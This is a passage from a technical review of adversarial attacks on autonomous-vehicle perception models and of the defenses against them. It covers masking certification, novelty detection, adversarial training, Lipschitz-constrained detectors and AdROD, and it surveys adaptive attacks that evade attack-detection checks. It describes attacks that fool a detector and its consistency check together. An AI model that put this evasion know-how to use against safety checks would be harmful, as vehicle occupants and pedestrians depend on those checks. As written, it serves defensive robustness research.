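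*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which extends patch-detection guarantees to images that the classifier gets wrong or whose masked copies get different labels. Earlier detection methods could give no guarantee for such images. *MRCert* (2026) claims to offer the first masking method that can restore the correct label with a guarantee when the image it receives in service already contains a patch. A vehicle would need this because it never sees the clean version of an attacked image.

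These advances don't automatically carry over to detectors. A defense can check whether a classifier gives every masked copy of an image the same label, but a detector returns a list of boxes that changes whenever a mask covers an object. DetectorGuard's second network is an adapted robust classifier, though, so Xiang and Mittal expect DetectorGuard to improve as such classifiers do.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar scene

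Novelty detection, also called anomaly detection, is designed for objects the detector has no class for, such as a sofa on the road, where masking doesn't help. Engineers train a model only on normal images, and the model then scores each region of a new image by how much it differs from those images. They don't need examples of sofas or of attacks, so in principle the approach isn't tied to any particular attack.

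Most current methods start with a network that was trained on other images and turns each region into a list of numbers, called features. They differ in how they measure the fit:

- *PatchCore* stores features from normal images and measures the distance to the most similar ones.
- *PaDiM* calculates which features are normal at each position in the image, so it can expect sky at the top and asphalt at the bottom.
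- *Dinomaly* trains a second network to reconstruct the features of normal images. A poor reconstruction suggests that the region contains something new.

PaDiM's score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here x stands for the features of the region, μ for their average at that position in normal images, and Σ for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average. The same difference from the average therefore gives a smaller D where normal images vary more.

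*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these methods on AnoVox, a dataset made with the CARLA simulator. The version it used has 1,850 images from 10 road scenes, and about 15% of the images show an unusual object in a critical place on the road. The table gives results for all eight methods with the same feature network, DeiT-Small. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unusual images the method finds. The pixel score measures how accurately the method marks the object within the image. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

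| Method | AUC for whole images | F1 for whole images | Pixel score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 28 ms |
| PatchCore | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 35 ms |
| Dinomaly | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 45 ms |
| PaDiM | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1,200 ms |
| RD4AD | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 103 ms |
| STFPM | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 35 ms |
| CFA | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 32 ms |
| SuperSimpleNet | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 32 ms |

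PatchCore recognized nearly all the unusual images but almost never marked the right place. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this failure to the method ignoring where in the image a region lies. They recommend Dinomaly with a smaller network, DeiT-Tiny, which reached an F1 score of 0.93 and the same pixel score as the larger version, while needing only 38 megabytes of memory and 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel processor. They write that the methods consistently take less than 50 milliseconds with the two smallest networks, but their table lists 150 milliseconds for PaDiM and 126 milliseconds for SuperSimpleNet.

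The F1 scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best result on the test images, while a carmaker has to choose it in advance. The normal images for training and testing also came from the same simulator, so the results don't show how many false alarms a new city or a dirty lens would cause. Dinomaly tended to miss small or distant objects and marked the wrong regions on curves. At highway speed, a car may have too little time to brake if the check recognizes an object only at close range.

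AnoVox contains unusual objects but no adversarial patches. A patch with strange colors might stand out as clearly as those objects, but an attacker could also choose a picture that looks normal.

### Attacks on end-to-end driving systems

*AD²* tests whether novelty detection also finds attacks, and whether a specially trained check does better. The researchers attacked two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA. Both use cameras and lidar, but only the camera images were under attack. They simulated three attacks:

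- *Poltergeist* directs sound waves at the motion sensors of the camera's image stabilizer, which blurs the image.
- *Steal Now, Attack Later* (SNAL) makes small digital changes to the image that cause object detectors to report many false objects.
- *Electromagnetic signal injection* (ESIA) disturbs the link between the camera's sensor and its processor, which adds colored strips to the image.

The driving score is the percentage of the route that the vehicle completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. When Poltergeist blurred every 11th image, or about two a second, Transfuser completed the route but hit vehicles twice, so its score was 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

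| Images blurred by Poltergeist | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

The drop of "up to 99%" that the paper reports comes from the bottom row. The other two attacks had less consistent effects. SNAL reduced Transfuser's score to 1.1 when it changed every fourth image, but only to 23.4 when it changed all of them. Interfuser scored 100 in some ESIA drives, more than without any attack, because it drove so cautiously on the clean drive that it ran out of time. All the drives used the same 1.1-kilometer route, apparently with only one drive per setting, so chance may explain many of the differences, though it is unlikely to explain the collapse under constant blur.

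For the novelty test, the researchers compared the features of clean and attacked images without training the method on examples of attacks. The blurred images were partly separate from the clean ones, but the images attacked with SNAL and ESIA were mixed in with clean images. So a method that needs no examples of attacks can still miss most attacks.

### Why training on known attacks proves little about new ones

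The trained check did much better. It turns each of six images (three cameras at two successive moments) into 64 numbers. One part of the network then compares the cameras, and another compares the two moments. The output is one of four labels: clean, Poltergeist, SNAL or ESIA. After training on 11,210 examples, the check correctly labeled all 4,450 test examples, which came from a different route, in 0.16 milliseconds each. CyberDet, the best of the older methods tested, labeled 98.1% correctly and took 0.26 milliseconds each.

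But the test used the same three attacks as the training. A network trained this way learns whatever distinguishes the examples most easily, which may be blur or colored strips rather than disagreement between cameras. The comparison supports this suspicion, because an older method that measures only sharpness caught every blurred image and mistook less than 1% of the others for blurred ones. The attacks also affected all three cameras at once, and in some examples at both moments, so equally blurred views may still have agreed with each other.

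The check also has no label for "unknown attack". If an attacker shines a laser into the lens, the network has to choose one of its four labels, which include "clean". Training the check without one of the attacks and then testing it on that attack would be a fairer way to evaluate the claim that it recognizes inconsistency in general. Until someone does this, the perfect score shows only that the check recognizes three known attacks in simulation. The attackers also didn't know about the check, a problem covered in a later section.

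The false positive rate of zero also calls for caution. With no false alarms in 1,780 clean examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, even if all the examples were independent. At 20 images a second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds.

### What remains to check without boxes

Even without boxes or tracks, an end-to-end system has inputs, and it has to produce a path or a control command. That leaves several places for a check:

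- *The camera images.* Novelty detection and the trained check from *AD²* need nothing else.
- *The other sensors.* AION can still test whether camera and lidar data come from the same moment.
- *Intermediate results.* Some end-to-end systems do report objects. Interfuser predicts a map of the objects around the vehicle, and a check could compare this map with the lidar data.
- *The planned path.* Transfuser and Interfuser both predict points that the vehicle should drive through. If the lidar measures an obstacle there, the path is wrong whatever the cause.
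- *The vehicle's movement.* VisionGuard can still monitor this.

Interfuser already has a safety controller that limits its actions based on its predictions. The researchers believe this is why the attacks generally affected it less than Transfuser, and also why it made unnecessary stops that kept it from finishing the route when there was no attack. The controller couldn't prevent the collapse under constant blur because it relies on predictions that the attack can corrupt. A path check that used only lidar data would not have this weakness.

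Masking is harder to adapt to systems that output driving commands. A detector can recognize a pedestrian in half an image, but a driving system that sees only half the road may correctly steer differently. If its commands change from one masked copy to the next, the cause may be the mask rather than a patch.

### An unusual image or a wrong detection

Checks on the image alone are limited because an unusual image can lead to a correct result and an ordinary image to a wrong one. In *AD²*, for example, Transfuser completed the route without an infraction even though strong electromagnetic interference disturbed every fourth image. The trained check recognized all such images in its own test, so it would presumably have raised alarms throughout the drive, and stopping the vehicle each time would have caused more disruption than the attack did.

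ObjectSeeker's tests contain many examples of the second case. At the settings used for VOC, the detector missed one in five objects in ordinary, unattacked photographs. A novelty check trained on similar photographs would have no basis for flagging these images, because a small or partly hidden person is not unusual.

Genilotti and colleagues didn't run an object detector on the AnoVox images, so their results don't show how many of the unusual objects a vehicle would have overlooked. A detector might well label an overturned truck correctly, and an alarm would then add little. A vehicle could compare the unusual regions with the detector's boxes, much as DetectorGuard does with its own estimates. An unusual region in the vehicle's path that no box covers would justify a stronger response than one the detector has already identified. This comparison requires a method that marks the right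 place in the image, which rules out PatchCore despite its high AUC.

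## The case for building robustness into the detector

An alarm from an external check signals to the planner that the detector has probably made a mistake, but usually doesn't identify what is on the road. If a patch hides a pedestrian, the vehicle needs the pedestrian's position. A robust detector would find the pedestrian despite the patch, so the vehicle could brake or steer as usual.

If the detector gives the right answer, nobody has to choose a fallback for the vehicle to use after an alarm. Better training could also reduce errors from removal attacks, which leave an output check with no box or track to test. The manufacturer has only one model to maintain and no alarm threshold to adjust whenever the detector changes. Some methods also add no computing time in the vehicle, because all the extra work happens during training.

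No detector resists every attack. When a robust detector fails, it outputs wrong boxes like any other detector, and nothing warns the vehicle. The case for building in robustness therefore depends on how often the detector is right under attack and how much accuracy it loses when there is no attack.

### Training on the worst case

In ordinary training, a detector processes an image, a loss function measures how wrong the output is, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Adversarial training first alters the image to make the loss as large as possible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the usual formula:

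$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image from the training data D, y is the correct answer for it, and f_θ is the detector with weights θ. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, and ε limits its size. L is the loss, and the symbol E stands for the average over the training data. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

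1. For each image, find the allowed change that does the most damage to the current detector.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
3. Repeat both steps, because the new weights have new weak points.

Nobody can solve the first step exactly for a large network, so training programs usually search for a damaging change through several small adjustments. Each adjustment takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten adjustments per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long, although researchers have found ways to shorten it.

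Detectors add a complication because they can get an object's class or its position wrong. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) point out in *LipSSD* that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one choice of attack, attack strength and loss, so the resistance it builds may not carry over to other attacks.

The training often reduces accuracy on unaltered images as well. The detector has to produce the same output for an image and every allowed variation of it, so it can't rely on faint patterns that help with unaltered images but are easy for an attacker to reverse.

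*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture. The adversarially trained models lost between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy on average, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average loss was 8.5 points, and the models still labeled only 47% of attacked images correctly. Only two models had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. A detector may lose more or less accuracy than a classifier.

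### Kernels that depend on the image

Dong, Wei and Lin proposed RobustDet in 2022 to avoid this conflict. An ordinary detector processes clean and attacked images with the same weights, so adjusting them for one kind also affects the other. RobustDet changes some of its weights from image to image.

The weights in question are convolution kernels, small grids of numbers that a network slides across the image to find local patterns. RobustDet stores several kernels in place of each ordinary one and mixes them:

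$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

θ_i is one of the M stored kernels and π_i is its share in the mixture. A separate small network, the discriminator, examines the image first and determines the shares. It learns to produce different shares for clean and attacked images. With two stored kernels, for example, a clean image might get 90% of the first and 10% of the second, and an attacked image the reverse. Another component reconstructs a clean image from an attacked one.

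The discriminator resembles an external check, but it changes how the detector works instead of raising an alarm. According to Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm, who developed the comparison of boxes and masks, RobustDet has a higher mAP than two adversarial training methods on both clean and attacked images. Even at best, though, its mAP is about 20 points lower under attack than on clean images.

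### RobustDet against an external check

The Qualcomm researchers also compared their own check with RobustDet. They built RobustDet's mixed kernels into the Faster R-CNN detector and attacked it with the same method and strength as in their other tests.

| | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | With RobustDet's kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP, all objects | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Clean mAP, large objects | 54.4 | 36.7 |
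| mAP under attack, all objects | 0.18 | 6.2 |
| mAP under attack, large objects | 0.33 | 11.9 |

RobustDet's kernels thus reduced accuracy on clean images by a third and preserved about a fifth of the original clean accuracy under attack. Judged by average score, the kernels are worth having only if attackers alter more than about 63% of all images. Attacks on real roads are surely much rarer than that, although an average doesn't reflect that one pedestrian hidden by an attack can matter more than thousands of correct boxes.

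The external check flagged 99.9% of the attacked images, while the researchers gave RobustDet a "detection rate" of 19%. RobustDet was also larger (643 megabytes versus 350) and slower (11 images a second versus 20).

But the two detection rates measure different things. The check's rate is a true positive rate, the share of attacked images it flagged, while RobustDet's is the share of attacked images in which the detector's output agreed well enough with the true objects. In that 19% of images, the vehicle could have driven on normally. Flagging an image doesn't recover its objects, and the ordinary detector, with a mAP of 0.18, produced almost no correct detections for the vehicle to use after the alarm. The vehicle couldn't fall back on the segmentation model either, because the same images fooled it.

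RobustDet also faced a harder attack than the check did. The researchers computed the attack on RobustDet against RobustDet itself, but they tested the check on images designed to fool only the detector. The comparison excludes their adaptive attack, which was also designed to keep the two models in agreement.

RobustDet may also have been capable of better results. Its inventors developed it for another detector, SSD, and the Qualcomm researchers describe transferring the kernels and the discriminator but don't mention the reconstruction component. They acknowledge that the low clean mAP leaves room to adjust the training, which could improve both scores. They had also proposed the winning method, so they had less reason to tune RobustDet.

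One result counts against RobustDet regardless of what its tuning might have achieved. When the attack could change pixels by only a quarter as much, the ordinary detector still reached a mAP of 18.7. The version with RobustDet's kernels scored only 19.8 with no attack, so it could hardly have done much better than the ordinary detector under this weaker attack.

The comparison is weak evidence about built-in robustness in general. RobustDet is large and slow because its kernels take up four times the usual space, whereas adversarial training changes only the values of the weights. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that earlier work on robust detectors gave "a false sense of security". They got significantly better results by starting with an adversarially trained backbone, the part of a detector that extracts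 image features. Their method doesn't change the detector's structure. Comparing an external check with such a detector would be more informative.

### Retraining a driver-assistance model

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested several defenses on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system already in use. Its model estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. The researchers took recorded highway videos and altered the part of each image that showed this car. The strongest attack, Auto-PGD, raised the estimate by an average of 34 meters when that car was less than 20 meters away. With an error that large, the vehicle using OpenPilot may not brake in time.

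The table shows the average error that remained with each defense. A negative error means that the car ahead seemed closer than it was.

| Defense against Auto-PGD | Error at 0 to 20 m | Error at 60 to 80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Blurring the image | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
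| Repairing the image with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1 to 2 s |
| Training on images with random noise | 7.4 m | 7.0 m | None |
| Training on a mixture of four attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |

Retraining on the mixture did almost as well at close range as the best alternatives, without their drawbacks. The diffusion model is far too slow for driving, and random resizing makes distant cars seem so close that the vehicle might brake for no reason. The researchers conclude that adversarial training is "a straightforward and effective defense method".

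But the same retrained model had an average error of −43 meters at long range when the images contained only random noise. A car 70 meters ahead would seem to be 27 meters away. Without retraining, the error was 0.14 meters. The researchers suggest that the model gained robustness at close range by losing it at longer distances. That explanation doesn't fit the table well, since the model's long-range errors under the other three attacks were below 1.5 meters. The figure may come from something peculiar to this training run, or it may be a mistake. An engineer would have to find the cause before putting the model into a car.

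Training on random noise alone removed most of the close-range error, even though it requires no search for the worst change and so takes much less compute.

The second test used YOLOv8, a common detector, to find stop signs, and the choice of training attack mattered a great deal. Training on RP2, a method of designing stickers for road signs, made the detector more vulnerable to FGSM, a simple attack that changes the whole image in one step. Its mAP against FGSM fell from 73% to 41%. Training on the mixture of attacks raised the score against FGSM to 89% but lowered the score against RP2 from 89% to 82%.

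These results probably overstate the benefit of retraining, because the researchers apparently tested the retrained models on stored images that they had attacked using the original model. A real attacker could compute a new attack against the retrained model. *IPG* (2025), which covers training on automatically generated patches, tests this case. After training, newly computed patches succeeded about 35% less often, and accuracy on clean images was somewhat lower.

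### Limiting how much the output can change

The best recent results on driving images come from a different approach. Lébé and colleagues limit how strongly a detector can react to any change in the image. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for every image x and every change δ,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le K\,\|\delta\|$$

If a network's Lipschitz constant K is 1, its output can never change by more than its input does. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on K, so engineers can control K by building each layer with a constant of 1. This approach is attack-agnostic because it doesn't depend on examples of attacks.

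The researchers applied it to SSD, an older detector with a fairly simple structure. They constrained the layers that extract features and assign classes, but not the part that positions the boxes. They also tried a looser version, which allows a larger constant in return for better accuracy. Both versions took about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD, but neither adds computing time when the detector runs.

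The next table shows their results on KITTI, the German driving dataset, and on VOC, the everyday photographs from the masking tests. Every attack in the table tries to shift the boxes. The attacks are stronger on VOC, so only rows from the same dataset are comparable.

| Dataset and detector | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ordinary SSD | 79.8 | 27.5 |
| KITTI, looser limits | 80.0 | 63.8 |
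| KITTI, strict limits | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| VOC, ordinary SSD | 78.7 | 1.7 |
| VOC, adversarial training | 64.1 | 33.3 |
| VOC, looser limits | 65.1 | 7.2 |
| VOC, looser limits and adversarial training | 61.2 | 31.9 |

On KITTI, the looser version lost no clean accuracy. Under removal attacks, its mAP was 76.3, compared with 32.7 for the ordinary detector. This is the strongest evidence that a detector can still find objects that an attack is meant to hide.

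The usual trade-off appears on VOC, with losses of 14 to 18 points. The researchers suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on data like VOC, which has 20 classes, whereas their KITTI test had only cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A vehicle also has to recognize trucks, buses, signs and other objects, so its detector might lose more than the KITTI results suggest.

Combining the two methods helped against attacks that weren't part of the training. Against an attack meant to make the detector misclassify objects, the detector with both methods had a mAP of 53.7, compared with 38.4 for adversarial training alone. A single training setting controls the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, but engineers have to choose it before they know how often anyone will attack the vehicle.

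The KITTI attacks were extremely weak, however. An attack's size was measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and could be at most 1. That is enough to change one color value of one pixel over its full range. Spread evenly over a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image, it changes each value by about 0.14 of a brightness step on a 255-step scale. A 32-by-32-pixel patch that changes each value by half its range is nearly 28 times as large. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 cut the strict version's mAP from 70.4 to 48.9. Lébé and colleagues didn't test patches, so their results don't show that the detector would resist a sticker or a screen.

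### Switching on a group of detectors

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines an external check with a robust group of detectors. It keeps the ordinary detector and adds a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork generates a slightly different version of the detector from each set of random numbers. It can produce new versions for every image, so an attacker can't know in advance which versions a patch has to fool.

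Generating all the weights of a modern detector would require an enormous hypernetwork, so AdROD generates only a small correction to each layer:

$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

Θ contains the layer's original weights, and B and A are two narrow matrices whose product is the same size as Θ. For a layer with 512 by 512 weights, AdROD generates 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. This reduced the hypernetwork for a small YOLO detector from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. Training it took about ten hours on one graphics card and used no attacked images.

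AdROD also rearranges the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image, because varying the weights alone wasn't enough. The order depends on the same random numbers as the weights. Rearranging the pixels breaks up the fine pattern of a patch, and each version of the detector learns to work with its own arrangement. In a test with patches on stop signs, the attack succeeded in 73% of images without a defense, 61% with varied weights, 50% with rearranged pixels and 20% with both.

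Running ten versions on every image, a mode called AdROD-I, takes 13 times as long as running the ordinary detector. On an embedded computer, it managed only 5.4 images a second. The second mode, AdROD-II, uses a tracker to avoid most of this work:

1. The ordinary detector processes each image, and the tracker follows the position and size of every object.
2. If an object disappears suddenly, without first shrinking as it would when driving away or passing behind something, AdROD-II puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting where it should be.
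3. If the detector finds the object again within three images, AdROD-II removes it from the list. Otherwise, it starts the generated detectors one after another.
4. It accepts a detection only if it matches the predicted position of a watched object, and it stops as soon as it has found all of them.

When nothing suspicious happens, this adds only 3% to the detector's computing time. During an attack, AdROD-II took on average five times as long as the ordinary detector and processed 13.9 images a second.

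Wu and colleagues compared AdROD-I with a detector they adversarially trained on patched stop signs. The table shows how often digitally added patches succeeded, counting cases where the detector found the object but misclassified it or placed its box badly.

| Attacked object | No defense | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
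| Traffic light | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training worked as well as AdROD-I on the object it was trained to protect, but it did little to protect the detection of people. Both methods reduced clean mAP by about two points, from 56.2 to 53.9 with adversarial training and to 54.1 with AdROD-I. Building in robustness can therefore reduce clean mAP much less than it did in the RobustDet comparison, at least when the protection is narrow.

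In an outdoor test, a camera approached a stop sign with a printed patch from 20 meters away. The patch had no effect beyond 12 meters but hid the sign from the ordinary detector in every image taken between 8 and 4 meters away. AdROD-I reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.5% and AdROD-II to 5.8%. Both did worse in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where the sign looked smaller in the images. Depending on the patch, attacks there still succeeded in 22% to 31% of images with AdROD-I and in about 34% with AdROD-II.

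In simulations of whole drives toward an attacked stop sign, the vehicle never missed the sign in either mode at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed it because the tracker had too few images to establish a track before the sign disappeared. Misses became more common when the computer could process only 5 to 10 images a second, which is a concern for older vehicles.

AdROD-II combines advantages of both approaches. It leaves the ordinary detector's weights unchanged, and it restores the missing object instead of only raising an alarm. But the manufacturer needs access to the detector's weights to train the hypernetwork, and a supplier may not provide that access. AdROD-II also doesn't handle invented objects, and it can't help if a patch hides an object from the moment the object comes into view, because the tracker has never recorded it.

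If the generated detectors repeatedly fail to find a watched object, AdROD-II issues a warning and switches them off. The object may have been a false detection, or the attack may have fooled all of them. The vehicle can't distinguish these cases, so it still needs a fallback.

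## Whether a check survives an attacker who knows about it

An attacker can buy a production car, study its software and test patterns on it in private, so a carmaker has to assume that attackers will eventually learn about an external check. Many of the detection rates in the previous sections were measured against attackers who ignored the check, and these rates can fall sharply when the attacker takes it into account.

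*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a strict standard for testing a defense against an attacker who knows about it. An adaptive attack begins only once the defense is complete. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker can know and change. If the developers then modify the defense, they need a new adaptive attack.

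Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test each defense against three attackers with increasing knowledge: one who doesn't know the defense exists, one who knows its type and how its developers trained it, and one who also has the trained network. The second attacker can train a copy of the check, design an attack against the copy and hope that it also works on the original.

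### Earlier checks that failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten checks for image classifiers, taken from seven papers. (The literature calls such checks detectors, meaning detectors of attacks rather than objects.) None of the ten withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Five gave no additional protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the checks was a separate neural network trained to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the check together, they succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more than without the check. They found that checks that rely on a second network were the least effective of all. The lane verifier, PercepGuard and *AD²* also use a neural network to make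 the decision.

The most resistant check ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They looked for the reason instead of reporting that the check was robust, and found a flaw in how they had formulated the attack. After they corrected it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

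By 2020, nearly all papers on new defenses included an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reexamined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented every one. Several of them were checks:

- One compared a classifier's output for an image with its output after adding random noise. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. The new attack reduced this to 0%.
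- Another compared a speech recognizer's transcript of part of a recording with its transcript of the whole. This is a consistency check much like those for vehicles, and its developers had tried three adaptive attacks. An attacker who wanted to evade it had to change the sound by a median of 46 steps on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 steps without the check.
- A third used a separate adversarially trained network for each class. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to hold. Its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

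So "circumvented" can mean anything from a partial loss to a complete one. The developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. The results show that developers often fail to find the best attack on their own defense. All of the attacks changed stored images or recordings digitally, so they aren't evidence that a printed patch could circumvent a check in a moving car.

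### An attack on a context check

SCEME, the context check that Man and colleagues compared with PercepGuard, is closer to driving because it protects an object detector. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that fools the detector and also makes the rest of the scene fit the false result. In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the parking lot as a table. In another, the detector labeled the car as a bicycle and falsely detected a person on top of it.

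The table gives the share of all attempted attacks that fooled both the detector and SCEME. The attacked images came from VOC, the everyday photographs from the masking tests, and the threshold was low enough to flag 10% of clean images.

| Type of attack | Ignores SCEME | Adaptive, whole image | Adaptive, target object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 19% | 80% | 59% |
| Removal | 30% | 86% | 79% |
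| Creation | 39% | 66% | 33% |

The last column is the most relevant to vehicles, since a sticker or a screen covers only part of the scene. When limited to part of the image, the adaptive attack still worked for misclassification and removal, but for creation it did no better than the ordinary attack on the whole image. The attack also tended to succeed less often as the number of objects in the image grew, because it had to keep more of them consistent. VOC images contain only 2.3 objects on average, far fewer than a busy street has.

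Keeping the trained networks secret hardly helped. When Yin and colleagues trained a copy of the system on different images and attacked the copy, 81% of the misclassification attacks also fooled the original. Four of the six researchers had helped develop SCEME, so the test was not independent, but they had no reason to make their own check look weak.

### Turning a check into a robust classifier

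These failures might be a series of poor designs. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to expect more of them. He considers a classifier with a check that can reject an image. Let d be a way of measuring the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any pixel. The system is robust at distance ε for a clean image x if it meets two conditions:

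- It accepts x and gives it the right class.
- For every altered image within ε of x, it either gives the right class or rejects the image.

Tramèr proves that such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly classifies every image within ε/2 of x. The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the check accepts x̂, the classifier returns the class of x̂. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the check accepts and returns that image's class.

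The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the attacker has changed the image by at most ε/2. If the check accepts x̂, the class is right, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
2. If the check rejects x̂, the search always finds something. The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the check accepts it.
3. The search may come across a different image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

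$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

4. This means that x′ lies within ε of the clean image. The check accepts an image in that range only if its class is right, so the class of x′ is right too.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a check robust at ε.

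The new classifier is impractical because its search would take far too long, but its existence makes claims of very robust checks less believable. Researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers, and the main limit seems to be a lack of training data. They know of no way to make a trained classifier more robust by letting it compute for longer. A very robust check would therefore amount to a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr acknowledges that this last step is a judgment about the state of research, not part of the proof.

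His example is a check for small color photographs that has 90% accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. If such a check existed, there would also be a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best known classifier at the time reached about 79% at that limit.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published checks. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than any known one. He calls the implied robustness "far superior", although the margin ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points. One check reportedly achieved 75% accuracy at a distance where the implied classifier would have beaten a record of 30%. Another was said to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace the digit. Most of the papers had tested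 only fixed attacks and treated the results as applying to all attacks.

A modest claim can also be wrong, since one of the two checks that passed this test was the noise-based check that Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0%.

### Patches, video and trusted sensors

The theorem also covers object detectors if "the right class" becomes "the right list of objects". If a comparison of boxes and masks fully withstood changes of 16/255, the strength used in its developers' tests, that would imply the existence of a slow object detector that withstands 8/255. This would be remarkable, given how much accuracy robust object detectors lose under attack.

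For patches, the proof fails at the third step. Tramèr points out that patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and this measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the attacker puts a patch on the left of the image and the search changes a region of the same size on the right. The image now differs from the clean one in two places, and a check that withstands one patch isn't guaranteed to withstand two. A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which a check that withstands any two patches yields a slow classifier that withstands any one. But developers have mostly tested vehicle checks with a single patch, so this version has little bearing on their results.

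If the check also reads the vehicle's speed and the attacker can change only the images, the proof still works as long as the search leaves the speed reading unchanged. It then yields a slow classifier that reads both images and speed. The comparison with known classifiers no longer applies, however, because those take only a single image as input. A classifier that also received the vehicle's speed could rule out some classes regardless of the pixels, so high robustness would be less surprising in such a check, though the theorem doesn't show that any particular check has it.

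A trusted sensor also helps only with errors that its readings can contradict. The vehicle's speed can expose a car labeled as a person, but it can't reveal that a pedestrian is missing from the output. Someone has to make sure that the attacker can't tamper with the sensor's readings, because PercepGuard detected noticeably fewer attacks when the attacker could falsify the speed.

Using many images instead of one hinders an attacker less than it seems to, because ten images are mathematically one larger input. They resemble a trusted sensor only if the attacker can't alter some of them, such as those taken before the patch came into view. A printed patch is restricted by having to work at every distance and angle from which the camera sees it. But *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the changing angle. As the vehicle moves, a fixed pattern on an object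 makes the object's detected position shift smoothly, and the vehicle brakes for no reason. The researchers expect consistency checks and additional sensors to reduce the problem without removing it, but this is their assessment, not a test result. A check that looks for jitter or sudden jumps could miss this smooth false motion.

### How thoroughly researchers have attacked the vehicle checks

The developers of several vehicle checks ran adaptive attacks on their own checks. In every test in the table, the attacker knew how the check worked, but the tests differed widely in what the attacker could change.

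| Check | What the attacker could change | Test conditions | Adaptive attack by another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane verifier | Every pixel slightly, or one patch | Stored images | None known |
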